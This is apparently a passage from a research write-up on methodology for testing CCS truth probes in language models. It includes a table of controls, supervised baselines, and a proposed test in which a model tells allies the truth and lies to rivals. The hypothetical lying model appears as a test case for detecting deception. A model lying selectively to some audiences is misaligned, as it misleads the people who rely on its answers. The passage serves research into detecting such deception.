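| Control | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Fit the probe on ordinary prompts and freeze it | Finding a new direction and taking it for the old one |
| Fix which side means "true" on ordinary prompts | Scoring a complete reversal as high accuracy |
| Freeze and test random probes in the same way | Crediting CCS with robustness that most directions share |
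| Test a frozen supervised probe and one trained on both kinds of prompt | Confusing a failure of CCS with a loss of information |
| Score the output with its answers reversed | Crediting the probe with information the output still carries |
| Include questions on which the rival readings disagree | Taking another property for the truth |
| Split the results by the true answer | Taking a constant answer for partial deception |

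Nandi and colleagues met several of these conditions in 2023, with a frozen probe, a fixed side, and random and supervised baselines. However, they trained their supervised probe only on ordinary prompts. If such a probe fails along with CCS, an experimenter can train a second supervised probe on both ordinary and misleading prompts. If the second probe succeeds, the information is still there but the original direction no longer captures it correctly. If the second probe also fails, the information may be missing, or a linear probe may be unable to detect it. An experimenter should also report results twice, once with means computed from ordinary prompts and once with means computed from misleading ones.

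A probe can also be tested on questions that have no right answer. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a good probe should avoid classifying statements that are neither true nor false. CCS always picks one text from a pair, but the gap between its two scores should be small when both are nonsense. If a prefix gives the number of squigs in a bonk as 3 and the probe then scores "3" far above "5", the probe is probably responding to what the prompt mentions.

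Premise 2 needs its own evidence, but the prompts that best provide it are poor for testing whether a probe can outperform the model's output. A model that answers almost every question wrongly on request evidently still knows the answers, but simply reversing its output would then be right almost every time, so a probe has little room to do better. A probe has more room when the output is close to chance, but such output gives little evidence that the model still knows the answers.

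An experimenter could avoid this problem by mixing the two audiences of Jayabahu's game in equal numbers and using facts that the prompt doesn't state. A model that told allies the truth and lied to rivals would be right half the time, and would still be right half the time if all its answers were reversed. The consistent difference between the audiences would show that it knew the facts. A frozen CCS probe, with one side fixed as "true", would score well only if it were right for both audiences. Someone who knew the audience could still work out the truth from the model's answers, so the test would measure whether the probe works without that information. Prompts designed to mislead the probe itself would be a harder test.
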